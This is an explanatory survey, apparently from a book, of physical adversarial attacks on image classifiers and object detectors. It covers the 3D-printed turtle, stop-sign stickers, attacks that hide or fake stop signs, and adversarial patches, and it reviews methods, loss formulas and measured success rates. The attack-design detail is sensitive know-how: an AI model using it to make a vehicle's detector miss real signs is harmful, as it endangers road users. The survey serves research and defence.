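Borsukiewicz and colleagues intend their face paint for uses such as lawful protests and parades, and see it as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive, not to provide full anonymity. They argue that it offers criminals little, because covering the face is simpler and hides it better. The argument is good for dodging but doesn't apply to impersonation, because a covered face won't unlock another person's phone.

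## A 3D-printed turtle and the problem of viewpoint

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera sees the sign from many distances and angles. In the physical attacks of 2016, the camera viewed the printed pictures and eyeglass frames only from roughly straight ahead. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that perturbations like these would fail once the camera moved.

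They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped the signs out of 100 photos and digitally altered each one to fool YOLO, a widely used detector. To help the attacks succeed, they allowed much larger changes than earlier studies had, up to 51 on the 0–255 scale for the fast gradient sign method. They then printed the clean and altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which is like photographing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

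At 0.5 m, YOLO detected the clean signs in 65% of the photos and the signs altered by an iterative attack in 29%. At 1.5 m the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The destruction rate (the share of working digital examples that stopped working) rose from 32% to 86%.

Lu and colleagues also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one case YOLO misclassified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames, but recognised it in all the others. Otherwise its results for the altered and clean prints were similar.

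### Why distance weakens a pattern

They attributed this to scale. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so a sign three times as far away covers a ninth as many of them, and fine detail blurs together.

Suppose a perturbation is a checkerboard that brightens one square by 50 and darkens the next by 50, and each square fills exactly one camera pixel at 0.5 m. At 1.5 m, each pixel covers a block of nine squares. Five change its value in one direction and four in the other, so the value changes by only 50/9, or about 5.6. If the squares were three times as wide, each would fill one pixel at 1.5 m, and the camera would still record the full change of 50.

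One of the team's own results resembles this second case. They also computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, which were coarser. On signs altered this way with the fast method, YOLO's detection rate fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. This part of the test used only 30 signs, so the drop at 1.5 m was from about nine detections to two. Lu and colleagues concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance, which is not always close up.

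If so, a car would misread an altered sign only for a short part of its approach. Lu and colleagues suggested that the control system could take a majority vote over recent frames, because the correct readings would outnumber the wrong ones.

The experiment tested existing attacks fairly but didn't show the most an attacker could do. Lu and colleagues computed each perturbation for one fixed image and didn't allow for changes in distance. They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was also inefficient, because it pushed all the detector's outputs towards zero, including the positions of the boxes, instead of just the score for "stop sign". They ended by asking whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

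Anish Athalye, then at OpenAI, gave the first answer within days, and confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. In Athalye (2017), *Robust adversarial inputs*, a classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restores the label "tabby cat". Athalye then produced a picture of the cat that kept its wrong label across a range of sizes, and another that also kept it despite rotation, shifting and noise. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois researchers, told the news site Quartz that their paper had examined only whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was that more research was needed.

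### Averaging over many views

Athalye's method was expectation over transformation, the averaging method that Jan and colleagues later used for their printed pictures. Sharif and colleagues had averaged over a fixed set of photos, but here the computer generated as many views as needed.

The attacker starts by choosing a distribution of transformations, T, which describes what might happen to the picture before it reaches the classifier. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used a fairly simple distribution for flat pictures. Its transformations scaled the picture by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, moved it around the frame, changed its brightness and added noise.

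The attacker then looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))]  subject to  E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

Here t is a transformation drawn at random from T, and E is the average over these draws. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the target label y after the altered picture x′ is transformed. The second part limits the average distance d between x′ and the original x. Both are transformed before they are compared, so the limit applies to how different the object will look to the camera.

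In practice, the software turns the limit into a penalty and solves

minimise E[−log P(y | t(x′)) + λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖²]

LAB describes colours so that the distance between two of them roughly matches how different they look to people. A higher value of the constant λ makes the perturbation fainter but less reliable at fooling the classifier.

Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many views exactly, so at each step the software draws a few new transformations at random, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and changes the picture slightly.

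An early version of the paper, by Athalye and Sutskever (2017), showed that these fresh draws matter. It compared three attempts to make a classifier label a cat "oil filter" at every magnification from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at 1. An attack designed for the fixed magnifications 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those values but failed between them. Only the attack that drew magnifications at random worked across the whole range.

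### From a texture to a photograph

A solid object needs one more step, because the attacker controls the object's texture, not the picture the camera takes. The texture is a flat image that wraps round the surface like a label round a bottle. Rendering software turns the texture and shape into a picture from a given viewpoint, and the attacker needs to know how each value in the texture affects each pixel in that picture.

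Rendering software is complicated, but once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, the relationship can be written simply:

picture = Mx + b

Here x is the list of texture values, M is a large table of weights and b covers everything that does not depend on the texture, such as the background. M has one row for each pixel value and one column for each texture value. Nearly all of its entries are zero, because each pixel shows only a tiny spot on the object.

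For example, if a pixel falls halfway between texture points 7 and 8, its value might be 0.5x₇ + 0.5x₈. If the gradient shows that brightening this pixel by one unit would raise the target's score by 2, brightening either texture point by one unit would raise it by 1. The software makes this calculation for every pixel and adds up the results for each texture point. Points on the far side of the object get no gradient from this view, but they will get one when a later draw turns them towards the camera.

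Athalye and colleagues used an ordinary renderer to determine which texture points each pixel showed, and built a new M for every random viewpoint. For objects they planned to print, the distribution also included changes in lighting, camera noise and errors in the printed colours. The 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so measuring the palette in advance, as Sharif and colleagues had done for their printer, would not have worked well. The team instead looked for a texture that would tolerate a range of colour errors.

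### A worked example with two views

Suppose the attacker must choose between two perturbations for an object that the camera sees equally often from view A and view B. The first raises the target's score by 4 from view A but lowers it by 3 from view B. The second raises it by 1.5 from both views.

An attacker who optimises for view A alone picks the first, since 4 is more than 1.5. But the first adds only (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 on average across both views, so an attacker who optimises for the average picks the second.

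Whether either perturbation fools the classifier depends on how far the target label's score starts behind the correct label's. Suppose there are only two labels, and the target starts 1 point behind in both views. The first perturbation puts the target 3 points ahead from A but 4 points behind from B, so it fools the classifier only from A. The second puts the target half a point ahead from both.

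The real objective averages the log probability, not the score, which increases the second perturbation's advantage. Under the usual logistic conversion, the first perturbation gives the target probabilities of 95% and 2%, for an average loss of 2.03. The second gives 62% from both views, for a loss of 0.47. Raising a probability from 62% to 95% reduces the loss only a little, while a probability of 2% in one view increases it greatly.

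Expectation over transformation is designed to succeed from most views, but it does not guarantee success from all of them, because a perturbation can have a low average loss and still fail from a rare view. If the camera saw the object from A 95% of the time, the first perturbation's average loss would be only 0.25, and the software would choose it even though it fails completely from B.

### The turtle and the baseball

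Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used, and chose every target label at random. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier output the target label.

They first altered 1,000 ordinary photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, 96.4% of these trials succeeded. Even the least successful picture in the October 2017 draft worked in about 80% of its trials. After the same transformations, the classifier recognised the original pictures only 70% of the time, but it almost never gave them the target label.

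Solid objects were harder to attack, with an average success rate of 83.4% across 200 simulated objects, each viewed from 100 random positions. Success varied widely between objects. In the draft, which covered 100 objects, most attacks did very well but at least one never worked.

The team then had two objects printed in colour: a turtle that the classifier should label "rifle" and a baseball that it should label "espresso". They walked round each one, moved it up and down, and took 100 photos. Each photo counted as one trial:

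| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the textures caused the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery".

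The classifier didn't call the turtle a rifle in 18 of the 100 photos, and it didn't call the baseball an espresso in 41, but popular accounts claimed that the attack always worked. LabSix, the team's research group, wrote in *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) that the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle "at every viewpoint" and the baseball an espresso "at every angle". MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, made much the same claim in a news item, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*. The October draft also claimed success from every viewpoint, but a table a few pages later contradicts this.

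The claim is closer to the truth if any wrong answer counts as a success, because the classifier misclassified 98% of the turtle photos and 90% of the baseball photos. But the targeted attack was tried on two objects and worked in little more than half of the photos of one of them, so the method does not work from every angle. The final paper makes the more careful claim that the objects fool the classifier "over a variety of angles, viewpoints, and lighting conditions".

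The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the photographers did not choose the viewpoints at random and photos taken during one walk round an object resemble each other. If most of the photos had shown the side of the turtle where the attack was weakest, the classifier would have been right more than 2% of the time.

### What the turtle did and did not refute

The turtle showed that an object can be built to fool a classifier under most viewing conditions, which settled the general question Lu and colleagues had raised. A moving camera is therefore not a defence in itself. Majority voting across frames doesn't help either, because it requires the classifier to label most frames correctly, and the classifier did so for 2% of the turtle frames and 10% of the baseball frames.

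The method also undermined defences that randomly resize, shift or otherwise alter an image before classifying it, because an attacker can add those changes to the distribution and optimise for them too.

But Lu and colleagues were right that the standard attacks were fragile, and the turtle did not show that a car would miss a stop sign. It fooled a classifier, while their test used a detector. The turtle was also designed for a much smaller range of distances. The simulated camera was between 2.5 and 3 units away, a ratio of 1.2, while the two distances in the stop-sign test differed by a factor of 3. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that the objects were misclassified from different angles but "at a roughly fixed distance".

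Distance has remained a problem for physical attacks. According to *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024), patterns meant to hide people from detectors commonly work less well at medium and long range, partly because what works best up close conflicts with what works best far away. Averaging over distances can produce a compromise, but it may be weak at every distance.

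The settings were also simple, with a single plain colour as each simulated background. LabSix showed photos of the objects against backgrounds that should have helped the classifier, such as the baseball in a baseball mitt. The objects still fooled the classifier, but LabSix gave no success rate for these photos.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the attack was white-box, and the team tested the printed objects only on the classifier they had designed them for. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) used an attack that adjusts the colour and position of every point on an object's surface. It made the classifier it was designed for give the chosen label in 99.9% of simulated views, but it worked in only 0.8–8.7% of views on ten other classifiers, so an attacker who didn't know which model a system used would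 mostly have failed.

Huang and colleagues then solved much of the problem. They adjusted a neural network that generates the colours for the whole object, instead of adjusting the colour of each point separately. This made the pattern less dependent on the quirks of one classifier. They printed 20 objects and filmed each one for about 20 seconds while circling it with a phone, counting every frame as a trial. Depending on the background, the attacked classifiers gave the chosen label in 76–92% of frames, and other classifiers did so in 21–90%. White-box access is therefore less essential than it was in 2017, though an attacker can't count on success against an unknown model.

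### The price of a wider range of views

A perturbation generally has to be larger to work from more views. In the two-view example, the perturbation that worked from both sides added only 1.5 to the score from each, while the specialised one added 4 from A. If the target had started 2 points behind instead of 1, the perturbation for both sides would have failed unless the attacker made it stronger.

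Athalye and colleagues found that a picture needs less alteration to withstand rotation alone than rotation, shifting and resizing together, and that solid objects generally need more than flat pictures. Some of their altered objects looked the same as the originals, but others had noticeable markings. The team required only that a person could still tell what the object was. The method isn't guaranteed to work outside the chosen distribution of viewing conditions, so an object may fail in dim light or at a steep angle if the attacker left those out.

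A flat pattern also looks narrower as the camera moves to the side, and eventually disappears. A turtle with an adversarial texture all over always has some of it facing the camera. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, designed patterns using expectation over transformation and stuck printed copies on seven flat or nearly flat objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. They photographed each object from about 300 positions. In photos taken from less than a metre away, the classifier gave the chosen label 62.6% of the time at angles below 15 degrees, 30.2% between 15 and 45 degrees, and 0.2% beyond 45.

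The decline was less regular farther away. Between 1 and 3 metres, the success rate was highest at the steepest angles, at 66.9%. Beyond 3 metres, it fell to 20–25% at the angles tested. The photos in each group may have shown different mixtures of objects, some easier to attack than others, so these figures don't establish a general rule about angle.

Yuan and Zhang also used computer reconstructions of real scenes to find out which parts of the method mattered. Patterns designed without expectation over transformation worked almost only near the original viewpoint. Adding changes in position, size and perspective helped most, although very large changes brought little further benefit. Simulating only blur, noise or a poor camera hardly helped.

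Their comparison shows that simulations can overstate an attack's success rate. A common shortcut is to stretch and rotate a digital pattern and paste it into a picture of the scene. For close-up views beyond 45 degrees, this predicted a success rate of 59.9%, but the printed patterns succeeded in only 0.2% of photos. The pasted pattern stayed readable at angles where the real one was barely visible to the camera.

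Solid objects can avoid some of this loss, and researchers have begun to test them on robots. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes cubes and cylinders with adversarial textures, designed in simulation to mislead the software that turns a robot's camera images into movements. The printed versions also misled the software, though slightly less often, a drop the paper attributes to differences in lighting, shadows and print quality.

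## Stickers on a stop sign

Athalye and colleagues printed small objects whose entire surface was adversarial, but someone who wants to interfere with traffic has to alter a sign that is already by the road. In 2017, at about the same time, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a full-sized American stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign.

The result started an argument about what it meant for cars. A car's software has to find a sign before labeling it, but the classifier in this experiment received pictures a person had already cropped.

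### Designing the stickers

The method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP₂), looks for the colour change δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS(M · δ) + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y*)]

M is the mask, a grid the same size as the classifier's input, with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the colour and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the stickers. The first term measures the size of the remaining change, and the constant λ sets that term's weight. NPS is the non-printability score from the eyeglass experiments.

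The last term is the attack. In it, xᵢ is one picture of the sign, f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that label. E is the average over many pictures. Tᵢ fits the stickers to picture i, so if the sign is rotated in that picture, the stickers rotate with it.

This method is close to expectation over transformation, for which Athalye and colleagues simulated all the viewing conditions. Eykholt and colleagues instead photographed real signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated changes in cropping, brightness and position. They argued that simulation alone can miss subtle physical effects.

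They also found that the position of the stickers mattered, and chose it in two passes. In the first pass, the mask covered the whole sign, and the software measured the perturbation as the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). This favours a few large changes where the classifier is most sensitive, and those are good places for stickers. In the second pass, the mask covered only those places, and the software used the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the L2 norm).

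To see why the two measures behave differently, suppose the target's score has to rise by 6, and each unit of change raises it by 3 at spot A and by 2 at spot B. Changing A alone by 2 units would be enough, and the size of that change is 2 under either measure. Changing A by 1.38 units and B by 0.92 has the same effect on the score, but this change measures 2.3 under L1 and 1.7 under L2. The first pass, which uses L1, would therefore change only A, while the second, which uses L2, would change both.

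Finally, the team shaped the mask to look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

### Fifteen positions and a moving car

Eykholt and colleagues built two small classifiers to attack. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 kinds of American road sign and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The team trained GTSRB-CNN on a German collection of road-sign pictures, after replacing the stop signs with American ones, and it labelled 95.7% of its test pictures correctly. All the attacks were white-box and targeted.

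For the lab tests, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5–12 m) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Each photo was one trial, which counted only if the classifier recognised a clean sign from the same position. Beyond 20 feet, the team took photos only from straight ahead.

For the drive-by tests, a phone mounted on a car filmed the sign as the car approached from about 250 feet (76 m) away, on a straight track at up to 20 mph. The team classified every tenth frame because they expected a real car to skip frames and take a majority vote over the rest.

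| Alteration | Classifier | Target label | Lab photos | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

LISA-CNN recognised the clean sign every time in the tests, so the alterations caused these errors. The method also works on objects other than road signs. Inception v3 labelled a microwave with one sticker on it "phone" in nine photos out of ten.

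The samples are small, though. The lab figure of 100% comes from 15 photos of one sign, and some of them only just succeeded. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%. The lettered stickers failed in five photos, all taken from within 10 feet. A drive-by test covering 250 feet at a steady 20 mph would last about 8.5 seconds. At 30 frames a second, sampling every tenth frame would give about 26 frames, all from the same approach.

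The team cropped every picture by hand to match the pictures they had used to design the stickers. When they later tried random crops that kept at least most of the sign in view, the share of pictures that received the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. LISA-CNN still mislabeled 90% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN mislabeled all of them.

None of these tests used a self-driving car or software from one. Even so, Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an attack with high success rates in both the lab and the drive-by test would probably work in common driving conditions.

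### Two detectors that still found the signs

In October, the Illinois researchers who had doubted physical attacks in July replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran Eykholt and colleagues' photos and videos through the standard versions of YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another widely used detector.

Both detectors found the stop sign in every altered photo shown in the original paper. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Both missed signs that were small in the picture, YOLO more often than Faster R-CNN, and YOLO did better on higher-resolution video. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need statistics.

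Their test had a weakness that the paper did not address. Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, so running them on YOLO also tested whether the attack would transfer to a different model, which often fails even between classifiers. The result showed that these signs did not fool these detectors, but left open whether signs designed for a detector would.

### Why finding a sign differs from naming it

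In the more lasting part of the reply, Lu and colleagues explained that software for labeling close-cropped pictures of road signs is useful only as part of a system that finds the signs. They argued that cropping the pictures by hand was a poor stand-in for that system.

Cropping removes most of the effect of distance. Suppose the sign is 400 pixels wide in a photo taken from 5 feet away and 50 pixels wide in one taken from 40 feet. The classifiers accepted images only 32 pixels wide, so after cropping and resizing, the sign is nearly the same size in both, and the images differ mainly in sharpness. A close crop also undoes much of the slant when the camera is off to one side. The 15 positions were therefore a less demanding test than they appear.

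A detector predicts its own boxes, often imprecisely. Researchers commonly accept a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the detector's box is 15 pixels too far right and 15 too low, the overlap is 85 × 85 = 7,225 pixels and the total area is 12,775. The ratio is 0.57, so the box counts as correct. Scaled to a picture 32 pixels wide, the same error would move the stickers by about 5 pixels, so a pattern meant for a detector has to work wherever it lands in the box.

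Detectors also use context. YOLO makes its predictions for each part of a picture using features from well beyond the object, so it may recognise a stop sign partly from the pole or the road, which the attacker's stickers do not change.

Lu and colleagues' last argument was that an attacker might have to change more pixels to fool YOLO than to fool the classifiers. They estimated that each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 × 64 pixels, four times as many as the classifiers received. This argument is weaker than the others because a sticker that covers a fifth of a sign covers about a fifth of its pixels at any resolution.

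They said there was no evidence "as of writing" of a physical object that could fool a detector, without claiming that detectors were immune. They thought it more likely that a pattern would work occasionally, under the right viewing conditions.

### Designing for the detector

Both sides produced evidence within about two months. In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (December 2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues described a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stop sign with stickers on it only when the camera was close. They pointed out that a car that detects a sign from a few feet away probably cannot brake in time. The note gave few details of the method and no success rates.

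Lu and colleagues also fooled a detector that month. They designed patterns to lower Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across frames from 12 videos, printed three of them and attached them to a real sign. The two milder patterns made little difference. With the most extreme one, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for a smaller, unaltered sign nearby. When they limited the pattern to a small region, like a sticker, it worked only occasionally. They suggested that the need to predict boxes gives detectors a natural defence.

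*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes the sticker method in full. The detector YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 × 19 = 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. Each box has a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The detector reports a stop sign if even one box has a high enough score for "stop sign", so an attacker hiding the sign has to lower that score for every box.

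The new loss was the highest stop-sign probability in any box. Suppose the detector gives three boxes stop-sign probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and reports any box above 25%. Minimising the highest probability lowers the 90% until it reaches 60%, then lowers both until they are below 25%. Lowering only the first would not hide the sign, because the detector would still report the box at 60%.

Two other changes support points the Illinois group had made. Eykholt and colleagues found that their early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random at every step of the design. They also found that pixelated patterns worked badly from farther away, so they replaced the first term of the RP₂ formula with total variation, which favours smooth patches of colour.

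They tested a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, one above the word "STOP" and one below it. Each trial was one video frame, and a trial succeeded if the detector did not report a stop sign. They designed both alterations for YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test transfer:

| Detector | Alteration | Sign missed indoors | Sign missed outdoors |
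|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 (white-box) | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer) | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

So stickers could hide a sign from a detector, which the Illinois group had been unable to do reliably. The attack transferred much less well outdoors, and the figures for Faster R-CNN may overstate its success. The version tested reported an object only if it was at least 80% confident, so a sign detected with 70% confidence would have counted as missed.

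The paper gives no results for a clean sign filmed in the same way, so it is unclear how many of the misses the alterations caused. The filming distance is a bigger problem. Every video began 30 feet (9 m) from the sign, but a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 m to brake. To stop in time at that speed, a driverless car would have had to detect the sign before any of these videos began.

The team acknowledged that they had tested only a detector, not a moving vehicle or a complete driving system. They also reported early results for a "creation attack", which made YOLO v2 detect stop signs that were not there. With several copies of a printed sticker on a wall or cupboard, the attack worked in 25–79% of frames, depending on the video.

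### A real sign alongside

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) ran a drive-by test that did include a comparison. They attacked Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the picture that might contain an object and then classifies each one. A single sign can appear in many overlapping regions, so they used expectation over transformation to lower the average loss over all those regions.

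One step in the detector discards surplus regions, and gradients cannot pass through it. Chen and colleagues worked around this by running the detector, noting which regions it kept, and treating those as fixed while computing the next update to the pattern. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the lettering white so people could still read it.

They then put a printed sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 m) away, at 5–15 mph. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame. These are its results for the printed signs:

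| Pattern's aim | Frames | Labelled "stop sign" | Given another label | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| "Sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Any error | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

This is much stronger evidence than the 2018 sticker videos, because the attack lasted for the whole approach and the detector could detect a normal stop sign at those distances. A printed copy of a normal sign would have been a better comparison than a metal one, since paper and ink may look different to a camera. But it is very unlikely that printing alone would make the detector miss a sign in nearly every frame.

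Chen and colleagues describe their patterns as overt, and think a person would probably notice them but still recognise the stop sign. They also tried fainter versions in indoor photos taken from 15 positions. The strong "person" pattern produced the intended label in 87% of those photos, and the faint one in 13%.

The patterns also transferred unreliably to other detectors, so an attacker who did not know which detector a car used could not have relied on them. Chen and colleagues tested the indoor photos on seven other detectors. Four still detected a stop sign in at least 11 of the 15 "person" photos, while the other three did so in only one to four. The pattern that aimed for any error transferred worst, and all seven detected a stop sign in at least 12 of its photos.

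### Hiding signs and inventing them

By the end of 2018, an attack had reached more realistic distances. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) filmed signs from up to 25 m away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They studied hiding attacks, which stop a detector from finding an object, and appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there.

To hide a stop sign from YOLO v3, they minimised

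αC + βp + c/D

C is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, and p is the probability that the object is a stop sign. D measures how much the stickers change the numbers that the network's middle layers compute for the sign. The total is divided by D, so a larger change lowers it, and the attack disrupts the sign's features before they reach the last layer. The constants α, β and c weight the three parts.

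Adding the third part raised the success rate from 53% to 60% of frames filmed straight on from 5 to 25 m. Using realistic scenery instead of random backgrounds had helped more, raising the rate from 31% to 53% on its own. Zhao and colleagues collected street pictures from the web and pasted the sign into them beside a road.

Their reason for doing so supports the Illinois group's argument about context. Outdoors, stickers hid a sign from YOLO v3 in 76.6% of frames when the sign had no pole, and in 53% when it had one. Indoors, the figures were 100% and 92.4%. A stop sign is easiest to hide outside its usual setting, so indoor tests of loose signs make attacks look more effective than they would be on a street. This may also explain part of the gap between indoor and outdoor results in the earlier sticker tests.

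For the appearing attack, the researchers printed a poster 60 cm square that YOLO v3 would detect as a stop sign. From far away, the whole poster takes up a small part of the picture, while from nearby its centre alone takes up about as much. They therefore designed the centre to work at short range and the whole poster at long range. They aimed both patterns at the part of the detector that looks for small objects, which is easier to fool because it uses fewer pixels.

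The hiding attack worked better from far away, with an average success rate of 89% at 20–25 m and 70% at 10–15 m, while the appearing attack worked better nearby, succeeding in over 98% of frames at 5–10 m on a cloudy day. Zhao and colleagues also filmed from a car moving at about 30 km/h, starting 25 m away. On a straight road, the hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames and the appearing attack in 76%. When the car turned left at a crossroads, the rates were 60% and 78%. The camera was again a phone, and the system under attack did not control the car.

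How well the attacks worked on other detectors depended on which detector they were designed for. Outdoors, stickers designed for Faster R-CNN hid the sign from other detectors in 58–78% of frames, while those designed for YOLO v3 mostly hid it in less than 20%. The fake stop sign designed for YOLO v3 worked better on other detectors, three of which detected it in roughly half of the frames.

### How much depends on distance

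A single success rate for the whole approach to a sign can hide where along the way the attack worked. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on YOLO v2. With the same outdoor arrangement, the detector missed the sign in 61.0% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original 2018 test.

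They then changed how they filmed. Earlier tests had moved the camera straight towards the sign, but a car passes a sign that stands beside its lane. Wang and colleagues filmed along the direction of travel from 45 m to 4 m away, and recorded how often YOLO v2 detected each sign:

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Stickered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
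| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the whole approach, the attack had a success rate of 71.2%. But the same calculation gives 66.4% for a clean sign, because YOLO v2 could not detect any stop sign beyond about 20 m. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 m, and even at that range YOLO v2 usually detected the sign.

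In the table, YOLO v2 found the clean sign in every frame within 10 m. The stickers therefore probably caused most of the misses in the original 30-foot videos, which the 2018 paper had left uncertain. Those videos were fair evidence that stickers can fool a detector at close range, but they don't show much about whether stickers would make a car run a stop sign.

Zhao and colleagues' attack performed poorly in the same test, even though Zhao's team supplied the sticker images. YOLO v3 still detected the sign in at least 90% of frames at every distance up to 20 m. The stickers worked mainly at 20–25 m, where the detection rate was 38%, compared with 80% for a clean sign. A version designed for Faster R-CNN failed completely except at 40–45 m. Wang and colleagues note that their copy of Faster R-CNN may have differed from the one the attack originally targeted.

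But another study from the same laboratory got the opposite result. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) matched the original distances and designed new stickers. Their version of Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with the 60.5% originally reported. The attack clearly works, but its success rate seems to depend heavily on the exact detector, the print and the position of the camera, of which an attacker on a public road would control only the print.

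### Which claims survived

Eykholt and colleagues were right that stickers on an ordinary object can mislead a classifier from many distances and angles. They were also right that the method could be extended to detectors and still fit on stickers, which the Illinois group had doubted. Their suggestion that good results in a lab and a drive-by test would carry over to cars has not held up, because their classifier tests left out the step of finding the sign.

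The Illinois group's narrow claim that the 2017 signs did not fool standard detectors is still correct. The group also said that no physical object had yet been shown to fool them, which was true in October but out of date by December. They were right that detectors need different attacks, and later teams had to allow for position, overlapping boxes and background before theirs worked. Box prediction does make attacks harder, but attackers can overcome this "natural defence", usually with larger or more conspicuous patterns.

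Neither side showed a detector mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The detectors in these experiments recognised 80 everyday kinds of object, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) points out that the stop sign was the only traffic sign among them. An attack could make a detector miss the sign or label it a person or a ball, but not a speed limit sign. The most famous result of the sticker experiments, a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, comes from two small classifiers.

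### Later detectors

Detectors have become much better since YOLO v2, particularly at finding small and distant signs, but they are still not immune to attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a study from November 2025, tested an attack called DiffSign on printed stop-sign designs.

The designs were made using YOLO v5, and on average 90% of attempts succeeded against six other detectors, including YOLO v3, the much newer YOLO v11, and DETR. They transferred far better than ShapeShifter or the 2018 stickers.

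*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that in digital tests, about 93% of hiding attacks transferred between YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, even though the two detectors were trained on different sets of road signs. However, the YOLOv8 model scored only 64.9% on a standard measure of detection accuracy before any attack, so it was a fairly easy target.

*REAP* (Hingun, 2022) digitally pasted adversarial patches onto more than 14,000 real traffic signs in street photographs, matching each sign's angle and lighting. The patches did less harm than earlier work had suggested, and success in simpler simulations did not predict success in these more realistic ones. Attacks that transfer between public detectors may still fail on commercial products. When Wang and colleagues tried existing hiding attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign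 and vehicle had no effect.

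## Adversarial patches and clothing

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that makes a classifier label a whole picture "toaster". Unlike the stop-sign stickers, which had to go on a stop sign, it can be placed beside any object in any scene. The attacker doesn't need to alter the object or know the lighting, the camera angle or what else is in view. One person can therefore do the difficult work of designing a patch and share it as a file. Brown and colleagues included a patch in their paper and invited readers to print it.

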